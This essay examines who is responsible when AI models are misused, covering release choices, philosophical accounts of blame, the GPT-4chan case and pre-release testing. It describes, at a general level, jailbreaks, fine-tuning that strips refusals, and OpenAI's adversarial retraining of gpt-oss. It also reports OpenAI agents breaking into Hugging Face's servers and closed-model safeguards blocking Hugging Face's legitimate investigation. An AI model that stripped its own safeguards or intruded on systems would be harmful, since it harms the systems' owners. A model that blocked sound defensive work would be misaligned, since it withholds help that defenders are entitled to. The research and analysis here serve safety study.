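# Who is responsible for what capable AI models are used for, and what restricting them costs open research

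## How AI models are released, and who acts between training and harm

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working code. Once a developer (the organisation that trained the model) releases it, other people decide what to do with it. They write letters and software with it, build products on it, study it, and sometimes use it to run scams or break into computers. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much responsibility for that harm belongs to the developer and how much to the people who modified, deployed or used the model. They also disagree about how far developers should restrict access to models, since restrictions that keep criminals out often keep honest people out too.

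### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

What a model does with an input depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and change it. Everyone else has to send their inputs to someone who has the weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed if they stay with the developer. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), publishing the weights lets outsiders customise the model and run it on their own machines without sharing their data with the developer, but the developer can no longer see or control what they do.

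Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Changing the model's weights afterwards costs far less. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to teach them to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals.

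Refusals of this kind are a safeguard built into the weights. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs, staff and software that watch for suspicious patterns, and bans on offending accounts. Bengio and colleagues draw the same distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without the system's safeguards, and can weaken the built-in ones by fine-tuning. Users also find prompts that get past the safeguards of closed models ("jailbreaks"), but the developer has a chance to notice and can fix the fault for everyone at once.

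### The range of release choices

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download and so has a stake in openness, but Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale. Most of the present dispute concerns five release options.

| Release choice | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still see, change or withdraw |
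|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless the developer invites them in | Everything |
| Vetted access | Approved people or organisations can use the model, usually on servers the developer controls | Knows who the users are and can monitor their work; can change the model or end a customer's access |
| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel for other software), and can sometimes fine-tune it there | Can monitor use, add filters, ban accounts, replace the model or switch it off |
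| Open weights | Anyone can download, run, fine-tune and pass on the model, within the terms of its licence | Sees nothing of private use; can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one |
| Full open source | All of that for any purpose, and can also study how the developer built the model and build an equivalent | The same as with open weights |

Developers sometimes let outsiders examine unreleased models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation groups in November 2026 and promised them what it called deep access. The access was to include source code, training data and, for one group, unreleased models. OpenAI acknowledged that the assessments also served a commitment it had made to the White House.

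Developers now usually limit models that are very good at finding software flaws to vetted users. Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Through Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model went to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In October the company opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber in much the same way. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, requests must by default come from approved networks, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the customer is authorised to do. Both companies sell this restricted access.

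A developer can give vetted people the weights themselves, but it has to trust them not to pass the file on, because, as Solaiman points out, it cannot fully monitor whether they do. Weights can also leak before a staged release is complete. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

On a public hosted service, how much the developer can see of users' activity depends on how much data it keeps. Anthropic began storing customers' data for 30 days when it launched its model Fable 5. It said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that detecting misuse effectively requires comparing activity over time and across accounts. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found the rule difficult to work with. Users lose some privacy under this kind of oversight, and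 NTIA counts confidentiality among the benefits of running a model locally.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, and others can force it to do so. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and a companion model, Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Customers with harmless projects lost access too. An open-weight model cannot be fully withdrawn. A site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, which puts off casual users, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep and share it.

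An open-weight model may be free to download, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at the common precision of two bytes each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a standard AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory at about $25,000. Holding the model in memory would take 70 such chips, or $1.75 million, before servers and electricity. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter would reduce this to 18 chips and $450,000, but might lower the model's quality. Most people who want a model of this size will therefore rent the machines or pay a host to run it. Some small models, however, run on a personal computer.

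"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although company announcements and news reports often confuse the two. The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that anyone is free to use for any purpose without asking permission, to study, to modify and to share. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not publish all the data but must describe it completely, including any part it cannot share.

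CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts Kimi among the models that can be both open-weight and open source. But the licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as described in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from offering the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Open source requires that anyone can use a model without asking permission, so this term alone disqualifies K3.1 Pro. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls releasing weights without data and code "open distribution". He argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that universities should build fully open models, which would stand to benefit his own institute.

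### From developer to user

Five kinds of actor can come between a model's training and its effects in the world. The example used here starts with a real model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the rest is invented.

Moonshot, the developer, decided what went into training and removed cybersecurity data to limit misuse. By its own figures, this removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot also decided to offer the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and to publish the weights on 4 November, and it wrote the licence.

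Suppose a small software firm now fine-tunes the model on thousands of business letters to write good customer emails. The firm is a modifier. It chooses the new data, decides whether to check that the refusals survived the extra training, and chooses to publish the result. A host stores the file for download, or runs the model for a fee. It decides whether to inspect uploads, how to handle complaints and, if it runs the model, what records to keep. On Hugging Face, one such host, CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under a search term for models with their refusals removed.

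A furniture chain picks the email model and connects it to its customer database, which makes the chain the deployer. It decides which staff may use the model and whether a person must read each email before it is sent. An employee, the user, then types a request and acts on the output.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, runs them and offers the product to the public, so it can observe nearly every step except what users do with the answers. No one in the furniture example can observe that much, since Moonshot does not know that the shops exist, and the shops may never have heard of the firm that fine-tuned the model. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone has modified an open-weight model for harmful purposes. Researchers are also divided on responsibility for misuse. Solaiman cites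 a finding that about half of language technology researchers thought professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release.

### Misuse, malfunction and accident

The furniture shops can do harm in three ways. The first is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. For example, an employee might ask for an email that appears to come from the customers' bank and collects their passwords. The second is a malfunction, which Bengio and colleagues define as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. An employee might ask for an ordinary payment reminder, and the model might invent a debt that the customer does not owe. The third is an accident, in which nobody intends harm and no fault in the model causes it. An employee might send a correct reminder to the wrong mailing list, so that 4,000 strangers learn about one person's debt.

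The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Account bans do not prevent invented debts, and training the model better will not stop a clerk from choosing the wrong list. But the categories overlap in some cases, mainly because a malfunction is defined by the intentions of the developer *or* the user, and those can conflict. If the model writes the fake bank email despite being trained to refuse, it does what the user intended but not what the developer intended, so this is both misuse and malfunction. If the software firm had deliberately removed the refusals, it would be only misuse.

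In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face's servers. To Hugging Face this looked like any other attack, but ITPro describes the agents as having gone "rogue", which makes it a malfunction. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

### Open research and experimentation

The people who stand to lose from restrictions need different things. Academics study why models behave as they do. Some of that work requires only a hosted service, some requires the weights, and some requires the training data. Landay's example of research that requires the data is the study of how it shapes a model's cultural assumptions. Hobbyists want a model that runs on a home computer. Small companies take models they could never afford to train and adapt them for uses such as legal drafting, medical notes or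 a minority language that large developers have neglected. Some of these companies handle records that they cannot send to an outside server.

Much of what safety testers do looks like an attack. To find out how dangerous an open-weight model could become, a tester has to fine-tune it for harmful tasks and measure what it can do. OpenAI did this to its open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that the fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability.

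Anyone who needs open weights gives up some capability. As of early December 2026, the strongest publicly available model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads the open-weight models, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it about three months behind the closed ones.

When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, mistook the work for an attempted attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. The company turned instead to open-weight models, which were just as available to criminals. Moonshot's removal of hacking material, by contrast, leaves a weaker tool for both attackers and people testing their own security. Each limit on harmful use also limits some legitimate use. The question is which limits are worth that loss, and who along the chain should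 be responsible for the harm they don't prevent.

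## What makes someone responsible for another person's use of a model

People who argue about who is responsible for an AI harm often mean different things by the word. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated its different senses with a story about a drunken sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A court held him responsible for the deaths and the damage, and he was also morally responsible for them. According to *Hart on Responsibility*, Hart distinguished four senses: having a role, being a cause, being liable, and having the mental capacity to answer for one's actions. Porter and colleagues adapted the list for AI in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), replacing capacity with moral responsibility.

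Suppose an employee of the furniture chain uses its email model to send customers a fake message from their bank. Someone is a cause of the harm if it would not have happened without what they did. That includes the employee, the manager who hired them, the chain, the firm that fine-tuned the model, and Moonshot. Far fewer people deserve blame, which requires having done something wrong. Someone can also have a duty that comes with their role, and that duty exists before anything goes wrong. For example, the chain may have put someone in charge of checking what staff send. Owing compensation is separate from deserving blame, since a court might order the chain to repay the customers even if every manager behaved well.

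Researchers disagree about how these senses connect. Porter and colleagues treat causing a harm as necessary for both blame and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, accepts this for blame but points out that the law can hold someone "vicariously" responsible for a harm they did nothing to cause. The usual example is an employer who pays for an employee's wrongs. So a company can owe money for a scam without deserving blame for it. It can also deserve blame when no court would make it pay.

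### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action, and must have known enough about what they were doing and what could come of it. An employee forced at gunpoint to send the fake bank email doesn't meet the first condition, and one who forwards it believing the bank wrote it doesn't meet the second.

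People can be to blame for what they did not know if they should have found out. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me?* gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug to an allergic patient without asking about allergies. The doctor is negligent, which means causing harm by taking less care than one should have. A developer that never tests whether its model will help with scams is in a similar position.

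People can also be to blame for what they could not control at the time, if they gave up control earlier. *Proximate Cause in Moore's Act and Crime* (Katz, 2022) recounts the American case of Decina, a driver who had a seizure at the wheel and caused a fatal crash. He could do nothing during the seizure, but the court held him responsible because he knew he had seizures and had acted recklessly in starting to drive. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model can't stop a stranger from misusing it a year later, but the developer did control the decision to publish the weights.

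### The problem of many hands

These conditions are fairly simple to apply to one person, but much harder to apply when dozens of people each contributed a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for looking at what each individual caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought that two common answers, blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole organisation, both distort the idea of responsibility.

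"If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is a bad excuse. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson objects that if it excuses one person, it excuses everyone who could have taken their place, so nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient action been present. Ignorance is also a bad excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. An oil company executive cannot plead ignorance of a crew's skipped safety check if the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because the company rewarded speed. The executive need not have foreseen that particular mistake.

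Thompson admits that under this approach, even when every individual is blamed as far as is fair, the total blame can fall well short of the damage. He proposes putting named people in charge of finding and fixing flaws in how the organisation works, so that everyone knows in advance whose job it is. In terms of the four senses, he responds to a shortage of blame by creating new role duties.

Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She held that people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault, and argued that computers make both hard to establish. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, describes the four levels at which she saw this happening. Companies make software without any one person deciding everything. Within a company, separate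 groups write different parts, often using code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware, which may itself be faulty.

Machine learning involves even more people. Cooper and colleagues point out that small companies often build on a large general-purpose model that another company trained, and that this model is itself the work of many people. If the furniture chain's email model invents a debt, the cause might be Moonshot's training data, the letters that the software firm used for fine-tuning, or the way the chain connected the model to its customer database. Each of the three companies could have tested its own part and found nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, and they warn against accepting "bugs" as nobody's fault.

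The term "many hands" covers two different situations. Braham and van Hees call it a responsibility void when several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible, and fragmentation when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. If the software firm skipped its tests and the chain let the model send emails without human review, responsibility is fragmented, because the firm is responsible for the faulty model and the chain for letting the false demand reach a customer. It would be a void only if everyone had taken reasonable care and the customer had still received the false demand. Most cases that people call "nobody's fault" are probably fragmented, because somebody usually skipped a precaution.

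### When someone else makes the final choice

With deliberate misuse the difficulty is almost the reverse. There is an obvious wrongdoer, and the question is whether anyone else shares the blame.

Many people think that someone who contributes to a harm is less to blame if another person later freely chose to cause it. If a burglar breaks a window with a hammer, few would blame the shop that sold it, because the shop did not control the burglar or know about the plan. Respecting people as agents also means treating an adult who decides to do wrong as responsible for that decision. And a rule that made everyone answer for what others do with their help would leave people afraid to help anyone.

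However, some of this intuition may be a bias. In one of four studies in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), participants read about a driver who was speeding when he had an accident. They named him as the main cause more often if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide his parents' anniversary present, although his motive made no difference to the crash. When several acts contribute to a harm, people tend to choose the most blameworthy one as the real cause. When a scammer uses a model to cause harm, people may therefore underestimate how much a careless developer contributed.

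In some familiar cases, a later person's choice does little or nothing to excuse the person who acted earlier. Someone who sends a child to steal is still responsible, because the child does not fully understand the decision. Someone who lends a car for a robbery they know about is an accomplice. A bar that serves a visibly drunk customer is partly to blame if that customer then drives into someone, since watching for drunkenness is part of running a bar. Blaming the earlier person in these cases doesn't have to reduce the later person's blame. The drunk driver is no less guilty because the barman was careless. Likewise, showing that a model's user is fully to blame doesn't settle whether its developer is also to blame.

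### The tool principle: only the user is responsible

People who defend open release often compare models to tools. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A model is a tool, and tools do not make moral choices.
2. When someone does harm with a tool, the person who chose the harmful use is to blame.
3. The toolmaker did not make that choice.
4. So only the user is to blame.

Nissenbaum's work supports the first premise. Cooper and colleagues report that she compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. The comparison fits less well for models that carry out long tasks, though it is still hard to see what blaming one would achieve.

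The last step of the argument is weak. The toolmaker did not choose the harmful use, but it did make choices such as what to train the model on, whether to test it and whom to give it to. Nissenbaum's comparison shows that the bullet is not to blame, but it doesn't settle whether the dealer should have sold the gun. The argument also doesn't cover cases where no user meant any harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

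A defender of the principle that only the user is responsible can reply that it is meant for general-purpose tools. A company that makes word processors knows that some people will write threats with them, but few people think it should vet its customers. This reply is good for a model that does thousands of ordinary things, but it works less well for a model built to do one harmful thing, or for a maker who knows what a particular customer is planning. With those exceptions, the principle is only a starting assumption, which can be overturned by what the maker knew.

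### The foresight principle: developers answer for what they could foresee

The second argument begins with that knowledge:

1. A developer chooses whether to release a model, and how.
2. Someone who chooses to expose others to a risk that they could have foreseen shares the blame if the harm comes about.
3. Developers can foresee many kinds of misuse, even though they can't foresee who will commit them.
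4. So developers share the blame for foreseeable misuse.

Thompson's example of the oil executive shows why the third premise concerns only kinds of misuse. Otherwise any developer could avoid responsibility by pointing out that it had never heard of the criminal.

This reasoning would spread blame too widely. Suppose a model has ten million users and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it for fraud. The developer should expect about ten frauds, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000, so it is almost certain that someone will misuse the model. But the same arithmetic applies to telephones, cars and email, and hardly anyone wants their makers to share the blame for every crime committed with them.

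The best reply is to amend the second premise. Foreseeing a harm gives a developer a reason to act, and the developer is at fault if it took less care than it reasonably should have. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how much good the release does, and how burdensome the available precautions would be, including for honest users. The amended principle is far more plausible but harder to apply, because people who accept it can still disagree about all of these factors. Courts use their own foreseeability tests to decide who pays.

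### The control principle: responsibility follows the choice

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argued for a third view in *Responsibility follows control* in July 2026. He describes himself as firmly in the open-weights camp, and he co-founded Acquia, a company that sells services for Drupal sites. His argument can be put like this:

1. Whether a model does harm depends on several choices, and different people control them.
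2. Each of those people could have prevented or limited the harm by choosing differently.
3. People are responsible for the choices that they control.
4. So responsibility for one harm can fall on several people, each for their own choice.

Buytaert divides the choices among developers, hosts, product builders and users much as in the furniture example. He also lists the developer's testing and documentation, a host's limits on access, and the tools a product builder lets the model use.

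He compares this to Drupal. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the site owner is responsible for the fraud. But when someone privately reports a security hole, the Drupal team controls, and is responsible for, how quickly it prepares a fix and when it tells site owners. He also likes how governments regulate driving. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and many US states can hold a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later hurts someone.

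One objection to basing responsibility only on control is that it rewards developers for giving up control. A company that hosts its model can monitor users and ban scammers, so it is responsible if it fails to. A company that publishes the weights can do neither. By this standard, the second company is less responsible because it kept fewer means of preventing harm.

The reply, like the court's in Decina's case, is that giving up control is itself a choice, and the developer controlled that choice. Buytaert accepts something like this for extreme dangers. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, releasing it could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. But he would have a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similarly systemic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would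 meaningfully reduce the danger. Fraud and ordinary abuse do not count. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

That is a test for governments, and a release can be blameworthy long before it is dangerous enough to ban. We can also use control to identify who made a choice, but not to settle what they should have chosen. Hugging Face could in theory inspect every uploaded file. Whether it must depends on what it could expect to find and what the inspections would cost, which are the same questions we ask under the foresight principle. Buytaert himself says that control is not the only thing that matters. His principle is most useful for making sure that nobody in the chain is overlooked.

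### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a model that produced hateful text, used it and gave it away. His case is a good test of all three principles. He fine-tuned GPT-J, a general language model that the research group EleutherAI had released openly, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The board is notorious for racism, antisemitism and misogyny. Other researchers had collected and published the posts so that people could study the forum.

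Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/. According to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*, one bot ran for about 48 hours, joined by nine more for the last 24. In those last 24 hours, the bots left more than 15,000 posts, over 10% of the board's total for the day. Kilcher improved them and ran them for one more day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Some users guessed that they were dealing with a bot, partly because it kept posting empty replies, while others suspected government agents. Kilcher never told users that they were interacting with bots, as Brookings noted in a newsletter that month.

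On 3 June Kilcher released a video about the project and published the model on Hugging Face. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site removed access, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). He also published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots. In the documentation, Kilcher wrote that the model was very likely to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic text, and he strongly advised against deploying it without strict limits.

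Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wrote that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment, which exposed people, including teenagers, to hateful text without their knowledge or consent. Kilcher told Vice (*AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, 2022) that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and that the experiment was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He made several arguments in his defence, some better than others.

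Kilcher said that nobody had shown any actual harm, and that users of /pol/ expect bots and vile language anyway. His critics named no injured person. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, wrote only that it was "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge. But the absence of a known victim does not show that the risk was acceptable. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, compared the project to throwing gas station cards over a prison wall, which one can call stupid without waiting for the first fire. The deception also wronged the people on the board, whether or not it did them lasting damage.

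He also challenged his critics to name a harm that was possible with GPT-4chan but not with older models or "a simple database of swear words". This is close to the excuse that Thompson rejects. If Kilcher's bots posted 30,000 messages, it does not excuse him that someone else's bots could have posted similar ones. The argument works better as a defence of publishing the model, because his responsibility for that depends partly on how much easier he made it for others to cause harm. Kurenkov, a critic who later signed a statement against the project, answered that a model already tuned to produce hate saves a would-be harasser a lot of work.

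Kilcher also pointed out that he had withheld the bot code, which he told The Verge was "engineering-wise the hard part" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely*, 2022). This was a real precaution, but it also suggests he foresaw that someone might copy him, which weakens any claim that later misuse would have surprised him.

Kilcher published the model so that others could reproduce his results. GPT-4chan had scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and he took this as a sign that the test was flawed. Kurenkov noted that all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve its score just by forgetting things. In any case, researchers could have checked the result without a public download. Kilcher was already asking researchers to contact him for the records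 of the bots' conversations, and he could have shared the model the same way.

### The host and the open letter

Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models, first decided to leave this one up. In *Decision to Post*, a public discussion on the model's page, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". But he thought the model could help researchers study the forum and the weaknesses of existing tests. The company had required that Kilcher's warnings be clear and that visitors not be able to try the model directly on the page.

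Oakden-Rayner's main concern was that anyone could download the model. She had no objection to making such a model and testing it. She wrote that medical researchers often share sensitive data only with people who register, describe their project and sign an agreement, and she wanted the same for this model. Hugging Face was already working on a feature to restrict, or "gate", downloads. It rushed out a first version on 7 June and disabled access entirely soon afterwards. By then people had copied the model elsewhere, and one user of the discussion page posted a link to a copy on the Internet Archive.

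Kilcher had contacted the company before publishing. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, said the gating feature had not been ready and that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. So both Kilcher and the company controlled the timing of the release, and a short delay would have let them gate the model from the first day.

On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published a statement, *Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan*. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio. They called Kilcher's deployment "a clear example of irresponsible practice" and stressed that he had posted deceptively, without identifying the bots. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, and objected mainly to what Kilcher did with the model. People could therefore sign without opposing open release. James Landay, who now argues for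 fully open models, signed the statement.

Some critics of the project also objected to the statement. Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but said that a letter against one independent researcher seemed like "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* One can agree with this objection to the punishment and still think that Kilcher was to blame.

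Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, doubted that "the AI community" the signatories spoke for could have shared rules, and asked who would get to write them. She noted that most signatories worked at universities and large companies, while free models and data had let thousands of people outside those institutions do the same kind of work. Kilcher answered to no ethics board. Vee also listed other people and organizations that might be responsible: the anonymous posters, the researchers who collected their posts, OpenAI for developing powerful language models, and Hugging Face. This is the problem of many hands again, but responsibility for the posts on /pol/ is not hard to assign, because Kilcher chose the data, wrote the bots, switched them on and concealed what they were. The others made his project possible but made none of those choices.

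### Changing the case

All three principles make Kilcher responsible for the bots' posts because he both modified the model and used it. Seeing where the principles differ requires considering these two roles separately.

| Variant | Tool principle | Foresight principle | Control principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilcher only publishes the model | Nobody is to blame unless a user misuses it | Kilcher is at fault for taking a foreseeable risk that he could easily have reduced | Kilcher answers for training and publishing the model, Hugging Face for how it hosts it |
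| Kilcher only runs the bots and keeps the model private | Kilcher is to blame | Kilcher is to blame | Kilcher is responsible, since he made every relevant choice |
| Kilcher publishes the model and a stranger runs the bots | Only the stranger is to blame | The stranger is to blame, and Kilcher shares the blame | The stranger answers for the posts and the deception, Kilcher for open publication, Hugging Face for hosting |

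Responsibility is easy to assign in the bots-only variant. People can still disagree about how bad the posts were, but none of the three principles gives a reason to blame anyone else. Most of the signatories' complaint also still applies, because they stressed the deceptive posting.

If Kilcher only publishes the model, there may never be a victim, and a defender of the tool principle will then see nothing to discuss. On the foresight principle he can still be at fault, just as a driver who runs a red light is at fault even when the road is empty. His fault is more serious the more the model added to what harassers could already do, and Kilcher may be right that it added little. But the precaution of asking people to email him would have delayed hate-speech researchers by only a day or two, and hardly anyone else had a good reason to want the model.

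The variant with the stranger matters most for AI in general, because most developers do not misuse their own models. The tool principle is least convincing here. It puts Kilcher in the same position as the maker of a word processor, although he had trained the model to imitate a hateful forum and had predicted in writing what it would produce. The stranger chose freely and is fully to blame for the posts, but that does not excuse Kilcher for giving a tool so well suited to this use to anyone who wanted it. The control principle leads to much the same verdict, except that Hugging Face is also responsible, because it knew what the model was and at first left it open to everyone.

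Now suppose the stranger never touches Kilcher's model and instead fine-tunes GPT-J on the same public posts. The earlier party is now EleutherAI. Like Kilcher, it could have foreseen that somebody would do this sooner or later, but the two differ in how much prevention would have burdened harmless users. GPT-J had many harmless uses, and vetting everyone who wanted it would have inconvenienced all of those users in order to stop a few. Still, EleutherAI's decision to publish made a difference. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who had worked with GPT-3, pointed out that OpenAI's safeguards prevented people from building this kind of bot on that model, and that Kilcher had to use GPT-J instead.

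## What developers can foresee and prevent

EleutherAI could foresee only in general terms that somebody would misuse GPT-J. A developer that tests a model before release can find out much more precisely what harm it could help people do. How much the developer can do about that harm after release depends largely on whether it keeps the weights private.

### Testing before release

The most serious tests are for abilities that could help someone cause mass casualties or break into important computer systems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists three main methods. In an automated assessment, software scores the model on a fixed set of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, researchers give the model to some participants but not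 others and compare how the two groups do. For example, if 30 of 100 novices can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with the model and 20 of another 100 can without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

Companies compare the results with thresholds they set in advance. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards or restrict access. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly as an example. Many of these commitments are voluntary, and the companies that judge the results also make money from releasing models.

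Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. For example, a model that gives dangerous answers to 0.3% of typical requests has a 5% chance of giving none in a test of 1,000. The same model would give 30,000 dangerous answers to ten million such requests. Attackers also send requests unlike the typical ones, so the test may miss failures that they would find.

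Testers also have to use harmless substitutes, because building a weapon to test whether a model can help would be dangerous. These substitutes can mislead. For example, WMDP-Bio is a widely used set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

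A developer may therefore have to decide whether to release a model before it has a clear answer about the danger. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, but a company that has acknowledged a danger in writing can't later call it unforeseeable.

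### Testing the model that others could make

An attacker who has a model's weights can modify the model. Yet developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the published version refused unsafe requests, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about zero on one test about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues retrained it, it scored higher than their estimate of about 20% for human experts.

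These researchers all worked at OpenAI, which was deciding whether to publish gpt-oss. They tried to make the model as dangerous as a hostile modifier could, assuming that the modifier had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but lacked the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first altered the model so that it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with a web browser and specialised training material, and another at hacking, with 264 challenges from security competitions. They compared these versions with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both fields.

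In biology, the retraining helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

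The retraining made little difference to hacking ability. Every model scored 0% at attacking simulated computer networks unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands, rather than a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to existing risks, which contributed to its decision to publish.

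The researchers may have underestimated what a modifier could achieve. Their training sets were small, the software around the model was basic, and they did not try adding back the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could become. They measured what was possible in August 2025, but people can keep using the weights for years with better tools.

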